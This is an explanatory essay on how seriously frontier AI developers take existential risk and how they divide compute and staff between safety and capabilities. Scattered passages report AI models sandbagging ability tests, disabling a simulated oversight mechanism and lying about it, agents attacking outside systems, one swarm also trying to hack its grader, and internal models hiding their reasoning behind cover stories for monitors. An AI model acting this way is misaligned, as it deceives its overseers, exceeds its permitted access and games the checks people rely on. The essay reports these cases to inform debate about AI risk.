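# Whether major AI developers take existential risk seriously, and how they divide effort between safety and capabilities

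## The companies, the risk and the two questions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the worry that people could lose control of machines. Today some of the most prominent people who voice that worry run frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable yet, and they have kept building them. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025.

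Whether such a company takes the risk seriously can mean whether its people believe the danger is real, or how much of its effort goes to preventing it. The two questions call for different evidence, and people can get them wrong in different ways.

### The argument for existential risk

The argument for existential risk begins with what AI systems can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But if AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, systems that are better than people at most tasks could follow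 within years. People would find it hard to check or overrule what those systems do.

Such ability is dangerous if a system pursues something its makers did not intend, and training does not reliably prevent this. Developers adjust a model until its behaviour scores well rather than writing its goals directly, and a model with the wrong goal can still score well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis guided by over 100 experts, describes two ways this can happen. In the first, the score does not accurately measure what people want. In one experiment, AI systems rewarded for answers that human evaluators approved of became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being right. In the second, the score is sound but the model learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place.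 When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Testing should catch such errors, but it has become less dependable. Models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release. In others, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues stressed in February 2026 that these were laboratory cases and that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. Both points are now dated. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its real research infrastructure, though the episode fell far short of a permanent loss of human control.

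How much harm a misdirected system could do depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Developers and their customers make these deployment choices under competition. If a developer spends an extra month on testing, a rival can release first, and Bengio and colleagues warn of pressure to cut spending on safeguards when these are slow or costly to develop. These pressures make a developer's budget relevant to the size of the risk.

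Misuse is a second route to catastrophe. A model that does exactly what its user asks could help that user make a biological weapon. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would give novices meaningful help. Such an attack could kill a great many people, but whether it could end humanity is a separate question.

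Experts disagree about the whole chain. Some consider extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A person can therefore accept that training goes wrong and still think the danger is small because they expect monitoring to work. Belief in the risk also comes in degrees. A developer's chief executive may think catastrophe is unlikely, but still likely enough to justify a large effort.

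### The frontier developers

Epoch AI counts five American companies at the frontier of computing power. DeepSeek represents the Chinese developers in the table, which also include Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

| Developer | Founding year | Owner or legal form | Main models | Stated purpose |
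|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation's control | GPT | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Part of Google | Gemini | To build AI responsibly to benefit humanity |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation, on the stock market since November 2026 | Claude | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
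| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Part of Meta | Llama and successors | To bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone |
| SpaceX's AI arm | 2023, as xAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Grok | To understand the universe |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Private company with the backing of the hedge fund High-Flyer | DeepSeek | To develop AGI |

Microsoft is also relevant because it trains its own models, rents computing power to OpenAI and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business after the October 2025 reorganisation. The foundation that controls that business held 26%.

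Outsiders can learn little from the companies' stated purposes. The charter wording in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) could equally belong to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. When SpaceX absorbed xAI, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had first described the company's aim as a "truth seeking" AI with a rebellious streak. Stated purposes also change. A critic pointed out in Fortune (2026) that after OpenAI's reorganisation, neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, which makes the boards harder to hold to account. OpenAI answered that the new wording serves the same goal.

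Legal form is a somewhat firmer commitment. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh a public purpose against the interests of shareholders. Anthropic, which has this form, concedes that it only permits such weighing and does not make directors accountable to anyone outside the company. It therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of five trustees, to provide some of that accountability. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to conventional companies whose main business is advertising, and neither laboratory is itself a public benefit corporation.

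### How a developer's resources flow

The companies get their money from customers and investors and spend it mostly on chips and people. Revenue from customers does not yet cover the spending. OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025, and serving its users cost about $4 billion in computing alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. Research at this scale therefore depends on outside capital, which is why three of the companies turned to the stock market in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June for its own offering, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. A listing adds to the commercial pressure on a company because it brings in shareholders who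 expect a profit. It also requires the company to file an S-1, a disclosure document with legal liability for false statements, which can improve the evidence about the company.

The largest expense is compute, the use of specialised chips to train, study and run models. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers, and Anthropic rents some from SpaceX, a competitor. OpenAI's chips drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute that year served users. The other half was R&D compute, which companies use for research and training models.

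AI companies use most of their R&D compute for work that outsiders can hardly see, such as trying out ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs, which produce the released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. The error bars are wide. The Chinese figures start from the two companies' share-offering documents, while the OpenAI figure relies on Epoch AI's reading of press reports. But final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, even though they differ greatly in size (OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, MiniMax $141 million).

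Safety work aims to prevent serious harm from AI models, while capabilities work makes models able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Both use the same chips and people, and the boundary between them is disputed. Safety work also happens at several stages. Researchers run experiments on why models misbehave, testers probe a model before release, and safeguard classifiers (models that check requests and answers for misuse) run for as long as customers use the product. A safety share, the percentage of effort that goes to safety, therefore means little unless the total is specified. If a company uses half its compute for R&D and a tenth of that half for safety research, the share is 10% of R&D compute and 5% of all compute, not counting the classifiers.

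Chips also move easily from one use to another. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss, so total use fell by only about 2%. Restricting one dangerous model may therefore barely change the total amount of capabilities work.

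Staff time and computing power are becoming less separate as resources. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 standard workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at list prices. A safety team of twenty with a generous allowance of agents may now do more work than a team of forty without one, so headcounts and compute figures need to be read together.

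### Belief and allocation

Belief here means what leaders and staff think about the risk. Opinions can differ within a company, and the people who fear the technology most may not set the budget. Allocation means how the company divides its chips, money and working hours, which an accountant could in principle measure without knowing anyone's views about the future.

A company's stated belief in existential risk can be a poor guide to how much effort it puts into safety. Anthropic scores about as high on stated belief as any company could. Former OpenAI employees founded it to put safety first, and its most senior leaders have described the technology as an existential threat, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). Yet *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's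 own estimate that safety work took only about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. Conversely, a company whose leaders think talk of extinction is nonsense might spend heavily on safeguards because banks and hospitals will not buy a model that leaks data or helps criminals. That company might well score higher than Anthropic on allocation despite its low score on belief.

The share of resources a company gives to safety, high or low, does not prove whether it believes the risk is serious. A low share may mean that safety research needs more people and fewer chips than training does, or that the company has run out of good experiments to pay for.

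### Words, resources and conduct

The evidence on both questions comes from what companies say, what they spend and what they do when safety conflicts with their other goals. Statements are plentiful and bear directly on belief, but they are easy to make, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the company's listing that it could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing something like 90, with the surplus going into building the model "in the right way". Listeners cannot check this claim about how the company divides its effort.

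Spending figures are harder to explain away, but companies mostly compile their own, using their own definitions, and publish them when they choose. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to improve on this by tracking how developers allocate compute. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and verify such figures.

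Of the three kinds of evidence, conduct is the rarest, and it is also the most revealing when it requires a large sacrifice. But its motives can be unclear, because a company that delays a model may fear a catastrophe, a lawsuit or a bad review.

The game-theory idea of a costly signal helps identify which conduct reveals belief. Anyone can claim to care about an issue, so the claim carries little information. An expensive act carries more because, as Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains, only those who care enough will pay for it. Suppose a safety measure costs a company C, and looking responsible is worth R to any company, through customers, recruits and regulators. A company that fears catastrophe also values the protection itself, at V. It adopts the measure whenever C is less than R + V, while a company indifferent to catastrophe adopts it only when C is less than R. Adopting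 the measure therefore distinguishes the two only if C lies between R and R + V.

A lot of what companies present as proof of concern falls below that range, because the gain in reputation offsets what they give up. Some demands lie above it. A company that expects its rivals to carry on may think that stopping alone would give little protection. In that case V is small, and the company refuses even if its fear is sincere. C is often less than it seems, because chips taken from one project can go straight to another, as they did at OpenAI in August.

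CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a slightly wider definition that includes promises that would harm a company if it broke them. It distinguishes four ways in which the cost can arise. A company can bind itself with a public commitment, for example to test its models. It can spend money up front that it can't recover, for example on a large testing facility. It can take on a cost that falls due later, such as continuing outside verification. Or it can pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret. Among AI developers, the first kind is the most common and the easiest to escape. Most of them have published a safety framework, a set of rules that states which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The company that wrote the rules can usually rewrite them, and if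 it does so before a rule starts to bind, it risks only some of its reputation.

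## What companies, their leaders and their employees say about the risk

Warnings are easy to issue, so their details matter more than the fact that a company issues them. Some leaders only name the risk, while others engage with the argument for it by estimating its probability, describing how people could lose control of AI, or saying what would make their company change course. Being specific exposes them to more scrutiny, because outsiders can compare a stated probability with the company's budget, and a promise to stop with what the company does later.

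### From the founders' early writings to the statement of 2023

Some founders of AI companies warned about the risk before their companies had products to sell. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, argued in his 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that even a small chance of truly intelligent machines made it prudent to prepare. In a 2011 interview for the online forum LessWrong, he ranked AI as the century's top risk, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. In 2014 Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, compared work on AI to summoning a demon. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

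A few early statements about the risk proposed specific research or commitments. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei co-wrote while at Google, broke the worry into research problems, such as how to keep a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase in its path. He and his colleagues thought that researchers could study such accidents without invoking extreme scenarios. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. The suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would judge for itself which rivals were careful enough.

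Politicians took up the question because of ChatGPT. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, a senator read Altman his 2015 sentence, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked about his worst nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, but after another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, Altman said that the industry could cause significant harm to the world.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a blunter, one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Legg and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientist. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not. Musk had already signed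 a different letter in March, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and he founded xAI the same month.

The organisers kept the statement to one short sentence so that people who disagreed about other things could agree on it. Signatories did not have to say how likely extinction was or how it might happen, or commit to any action. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could sign alongside someone who put it at one in three. The statement established that the leaders of the three main developers would publicly treat extinction as a real possibility, which few executives in any industry have done about their own product. It did not show which of them would give anything up to prevent it.

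Some leaders and senior staff have given probabilities, though not of the same event.

| Person | Year | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within about a year of human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10% to 25% | A catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, including through misuse or war |
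| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 2024 | 10% to 20% | AI ending humanity, with no period given |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | 2026 | Above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |

Journalists tend to overlook these differences. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but when Amodei first gave it, in an interview, he was talking about a wider class of disasters. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, declines to give a figure. He said in 2025 that a number would imply more precision than anyone has, but that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. None of those who gave a figure derived it from a model that others could check, so the estimates show how worried these people are but can't settle how worried anyone should be.

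### The companies' positions in late 2026

Anthropic's leaders have written the most about the risk. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 19,000-word essay describing several routes to disaster, which Semafor lists as AI seizing power for itself, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. He took care to distance himself from "doomerism", which in his view peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often sounded like religion or science fiction. But he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than it had been then (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

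People who fear AI more than Amodei does objected to his account of how people could lose control of it. He had treated it as a hidden assumption of the pessimists that a powerful AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, replied that this was a carefully argued conclusion. The disagreement matters because a diligent company can test for such behaviour and train it away if it is one failure among many, but careful engineering may not be enough if very capable systems tend towards it by default.

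By September Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

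Amodei engages with the argument in a fairly demanding way, because he names a mechanism and a date. He will have been wrong if nothing of the kind is possible by September 2027. However, the disaster he describes in detail is economic. His only account of how it could become an existential catastrophe is that the damage would grow as AI became more powerful.

Amodei's remedy is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models. He proposed three steps. First, Anthropic would permanently embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the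 models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to doing psychology on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant faults, he said, so an extra year or two would now be worth having.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments choose to do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, but says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before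 using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the developers closely, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his central claim, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will do so for systems much smarter than people. He also doubts the promise to stop. Amodei, he says, names no finding that would change Anthropic's mind, so outsiders cannot tell when the condition for stopping has been met.

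OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The limits would restrict how capable it becomes relative to humanity, and could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman favour measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would tie the first threshold to people's ability to keep track of the models' behaviour.

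OpenAI says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken literally, that goes further than anything in Amodei's essays, since it ranks control above the whole project. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, is too quick to dismiss it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. A threshold tied to monitoring could become a real constraint if someone wrote it down in testable form, but until then there is nothing specific for OpenAI to violate.

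Google DeepMind's leaders accept the argument for existential risk but campaign on it less. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long technical plan that Legg and colleagues published in 2025, lists the permanent destruction of humanity among the severe harms that developers must prevent. It treats misalignment, where a model knowingly does what its makers do not want, as one of the main routes to such harms. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace than he was predicting would be good for society, though it would require coordination. Google itself has been more reserved. MINT Research, a digest of AI policy news, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an open letter on pacing in July 2026, but mentions Google only as an employer of signatories.

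Meta used to employ the best-known dissenter, LeCun, who called the idea of AI taking over "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023 and dismissed warnings of existential risk as "complete B.S." a year later. He has argued that large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. The first claim has been much harder to defend since November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased version of the company's language model. The second is true, but the worry about misdirected goals does not depend on a wish to dominate, since the agents that Amodei describes were trying to get a high score.

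Meta's tone had begun to change before LeCun left at the end of 2025. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He did not mention extinction or loss of control. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's laboratory, has been more direct. In a comment on the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI that could outperform the best people on almost every measure was very close and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

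Musk has warned of extinction for longer than any other head of a frontier developer, and he has been more open than most executives about building AI despite the danger. When he launched xAI in 2023, he made the unusual argument that an AI with maximum curiosity would be friendly to humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. But a curious AI might find people interesting without leaving them in charge. When he presented a new version of Grok in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely turn out well, and that even if it did not, he would like to be alive to see it.

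At Microsoft, the clearest statements come from Mustafa Suleyman, who signed the 2023 sentence while running another company and has since led Microsoft's AI laboratory. In November 2025 he described the aim as "humanist superintelligence", AI that stays within limits and under human control. A month later he said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape its control. Neither this commitment nor Amodei's promise to stop includes a test for when it would apply.

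Chinese developers have said much less publicly about the risk. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, rarely speaks in public, and his best-known interviews are about research and openness. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that the company's goal was superintelligence, which he presented as an opportunity. The evidence from China is mostly collective pledges. At Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu, now Z.ai, joined Western developers in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below agreed thresholds. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed domestic safety commitments that December. A pledge drafted by others is weak evidence of what a particular executive believes, and silence is weaker evidence still. An executive who keeps quiet about extinction may think it is nonsense, or may find the subject awkward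 because his company depends on the state's goodwill.

### What employees say

Employees know more than outsiders about unreleased models, and they have less reason than executives to promote the company. 1,134 of them published the pacing letter in July 2026. They wrote of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

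The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow AI down, which is a stronger demand. The signatories did not mention extinction. Brendan McCord, a critic quoted by MINT Research, said that the letter "secures agreement at an altitude where the main disagreement disappears". OpenAI argued that a federal evaluator should not be able to block a release, while Anthropic argued that government should have that power, and both could endorse the same text. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, saw the vagueness as useful. He signed to help make it common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

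It is hard to tell how many employees share the letter's view. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their number soon passed 1,300. Google's parent company and Meta together employ more than 200,000 people, so the signatories are a tiny share of all staff. They could be a substantial share of those who build frontier models, but they were self-selected, and people who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the letter.

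Signing the letter did not always mean dissenting from one's employer. Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the text. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with their company's leadership, while signing at Google or Meta may have taken more courage. The letter shows that concern about losing control of AI is respectable and widespread among people who develop it, including very senior ones, but not that most of them share it.

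On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also did not think that private companies should decide alone whether to take such a risk.

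Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend, responded to the resignation the next day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Stanciuc's version, that the company is not on a path to a plan, is slightly stronger than what Hubinger wrote.

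Coxon's resignation is credible evidence of his own views because he gave up his job, but it isn't evidence of what the colleagues who stayed believe. Some of them may share his estimate of the danger but disagree about what to do. Hubinger says "we", but he did not poll his colleagues, so he can speak only for his own estimate and perhaps for his team's mood.

In late November, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted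 the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first or had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

Mills drew on more than two dozen people "familiar with the internal debates", some of them outside the companies. The companies employ thousands of people between them, and frightened people are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The word "many" therefore rests on the sources' impression of their colleagues. But their accounts match what named people have said publicly. Hubinger had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Neither company denied the substance of the report. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the hardest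 safety work is still ahead.

### What Anthropic told investors

In the S-1 it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan wrote in Fortune that these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public. By contrast, Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

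The wording on existential risk in Anthropic's SEC filing is extraordinary for a prospectus but timid compared with the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The key sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reproduces in full, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", then says that sufficiently advanced systems could pose existential risks if developers did not build and run them with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic thus tells investors that some people are worried, but not that Amodei is one of them or that he has put the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10% or more. Nearly all of the roughly 90 pages on risk concern other threats, such as the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

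Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect the company from lawsuits. A company is harder to sue over a danger it has warned about, so omitting a danger creates far more legal risk than including one. The mention of existential risk is therefore weaker evidence of belief than it looks. The claims about present facts are stronger evidence, because a false one could bring a lawsuit. Anthropic wrote that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. It also wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure alignment may decline.

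The gap between what Anthropic tells the public and what it tells investors is widest on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making it the core of the business plan, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to build better AI. He also concludes from the filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The essays and the filing can be reconciled, since Amodei argued for coordinated pacing from the start. But the essays alone give the impression that Anthropic is reluctant to pursue self-improvement, and the filing does not.

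### Whether the warnings are marketing

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the whole record. They think the warnings are advertising, which lets the company that warns loudest present itself as the one to trust. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a positioning statement. The State of AI says that Anthropic gives up unusually little by talking about existential risk, and that the subject has set its products apart. Amodei himself supplies some of the best evidence for this view in his November essay, where he reports that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, that customers sometimes choose it for the same reason, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down. He offers this as proof that safety can spread through competition, but it also means that a reputation for worrying about AI helps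 Anthropic hire the people it most needs.

Other critics suspect that companies warn of the risk to win favourable regulation. Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, and a licensing system could shut out developers who give their models away. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI research team Google Brain, made this charge in 2023, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". OpenAI's actions also invite suspicion. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. The next month TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

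Anthropic's lobbying in July 2026 can be read either way. Two days after the pacing letter appeared, a Senate bill stalled partly over Anthropic's objections, according to an account relayed by MINT Research. The draft would have let the government go to court to block models that broke its rules. Anthropic wanted public disclosure of risks instead and opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power of that kind, although it said it wanted a stronger bill on catastrophic risk. Some congressional staff thought its approach would burden start-ups with paperwork while denying officials up-to-date information, an outcome almost exactly like the one the theory of regulatory capture predicts.

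The timing of these warnings is the best reply to the theory that they are marketing. Legg had no company when he wrote his thesis, and Altman had no laboratory in February 2015. Altman also voiced the worry privately in a May 2015 email to Musk, a potential backer. He wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded that almost certainly no one could. The email became public through their later lawsuit. These early statements do not prove that the same people are sincere now that they have products and shareholders, but they do rule out the idea that the fear was invented to sell chatbots.

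Defenders also note that Anthropic's warnings have hurt it politically, earning it the hostility of officials such as Sacks in a country whose government is a large customer. The most expensive quarrel, though, led President Trump to tell federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That refusal shows that the company will lose business over a principle, but the principle was not existential risk.

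The specific policies Anthropic has supported fit the capture theory poorly. California's SB 53, a transparency law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. In his November essay, Amodei also opposes weakening AI companies' liability for the harm they cause, a position Mowshowitz approves of, and asks Congress to let states set stricter rules in most areas. A company that wanted regulation to secure its market position would more naturally ask for one national standard and protection from lawsuits.

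Some defenders trust Amodei's sincerity. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge of self-interest because Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and concedes where he might be wrong. But a talented chief executive whose company has a lot to gain could write this way without being sincere.

Neither advertising nor sincere concern fully explains the warnings. Advertising does not easily explain why Hubinger would say publicly that his employer has no plan for its central problem, or why Coxon would give up a lucrative career to say that the danger is real. But people who sincerely expected a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might be expected to name the finding that would make them stop, and to warn investors as plainly as they warn everyone else. Amodei, Altman and Suleyman have each said that their companies would give up superintelligence rather than lose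 control of it, but none of them has said what evidence would convince him to give it up.

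## Why people who fear the technology build it

Many critics argue that anyone who believed the risk was large would stop building AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, says in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that the people scaling up AI "are doing something wrong". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

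The companies' leaders don't think one company could end the danger by stopping. If it could, the objection would be decisive. The leaders reason from four premises: someone will build advanced AI regardless; a careful developer lowers the total risk; useful safety research, and influence over rivals and governments, require being at the frontier; and researchers can solve the technical problem in time. A person who accepts all four can think catastrophe is quite likely and still consider leaving the field more dangerous than staying.

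### The case for taking part

The belief that AI is inevitable is older than most of the companies building it. Altman told Musk in a May 2015 email that he thought nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. Amodei fears that authoritarian states would otherwise get there first, and adds that abstaining could also deprive people of the benefits. OpenAI argues in its November proposal that competition between developers helps prevent a concentration of power. On that view, adding a developer is good even if it is no more careful than the others.

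Greg Brockman described a modest version of the argument in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Before he co-founded OpenAI, he thought that helping AI go "slightly better than it would without me" would be the best use of his career. This reasoning is easier to defend for a single engineer, whose departure would hardly change when advanced AI arrives, than for a company that raises billions of dollars.

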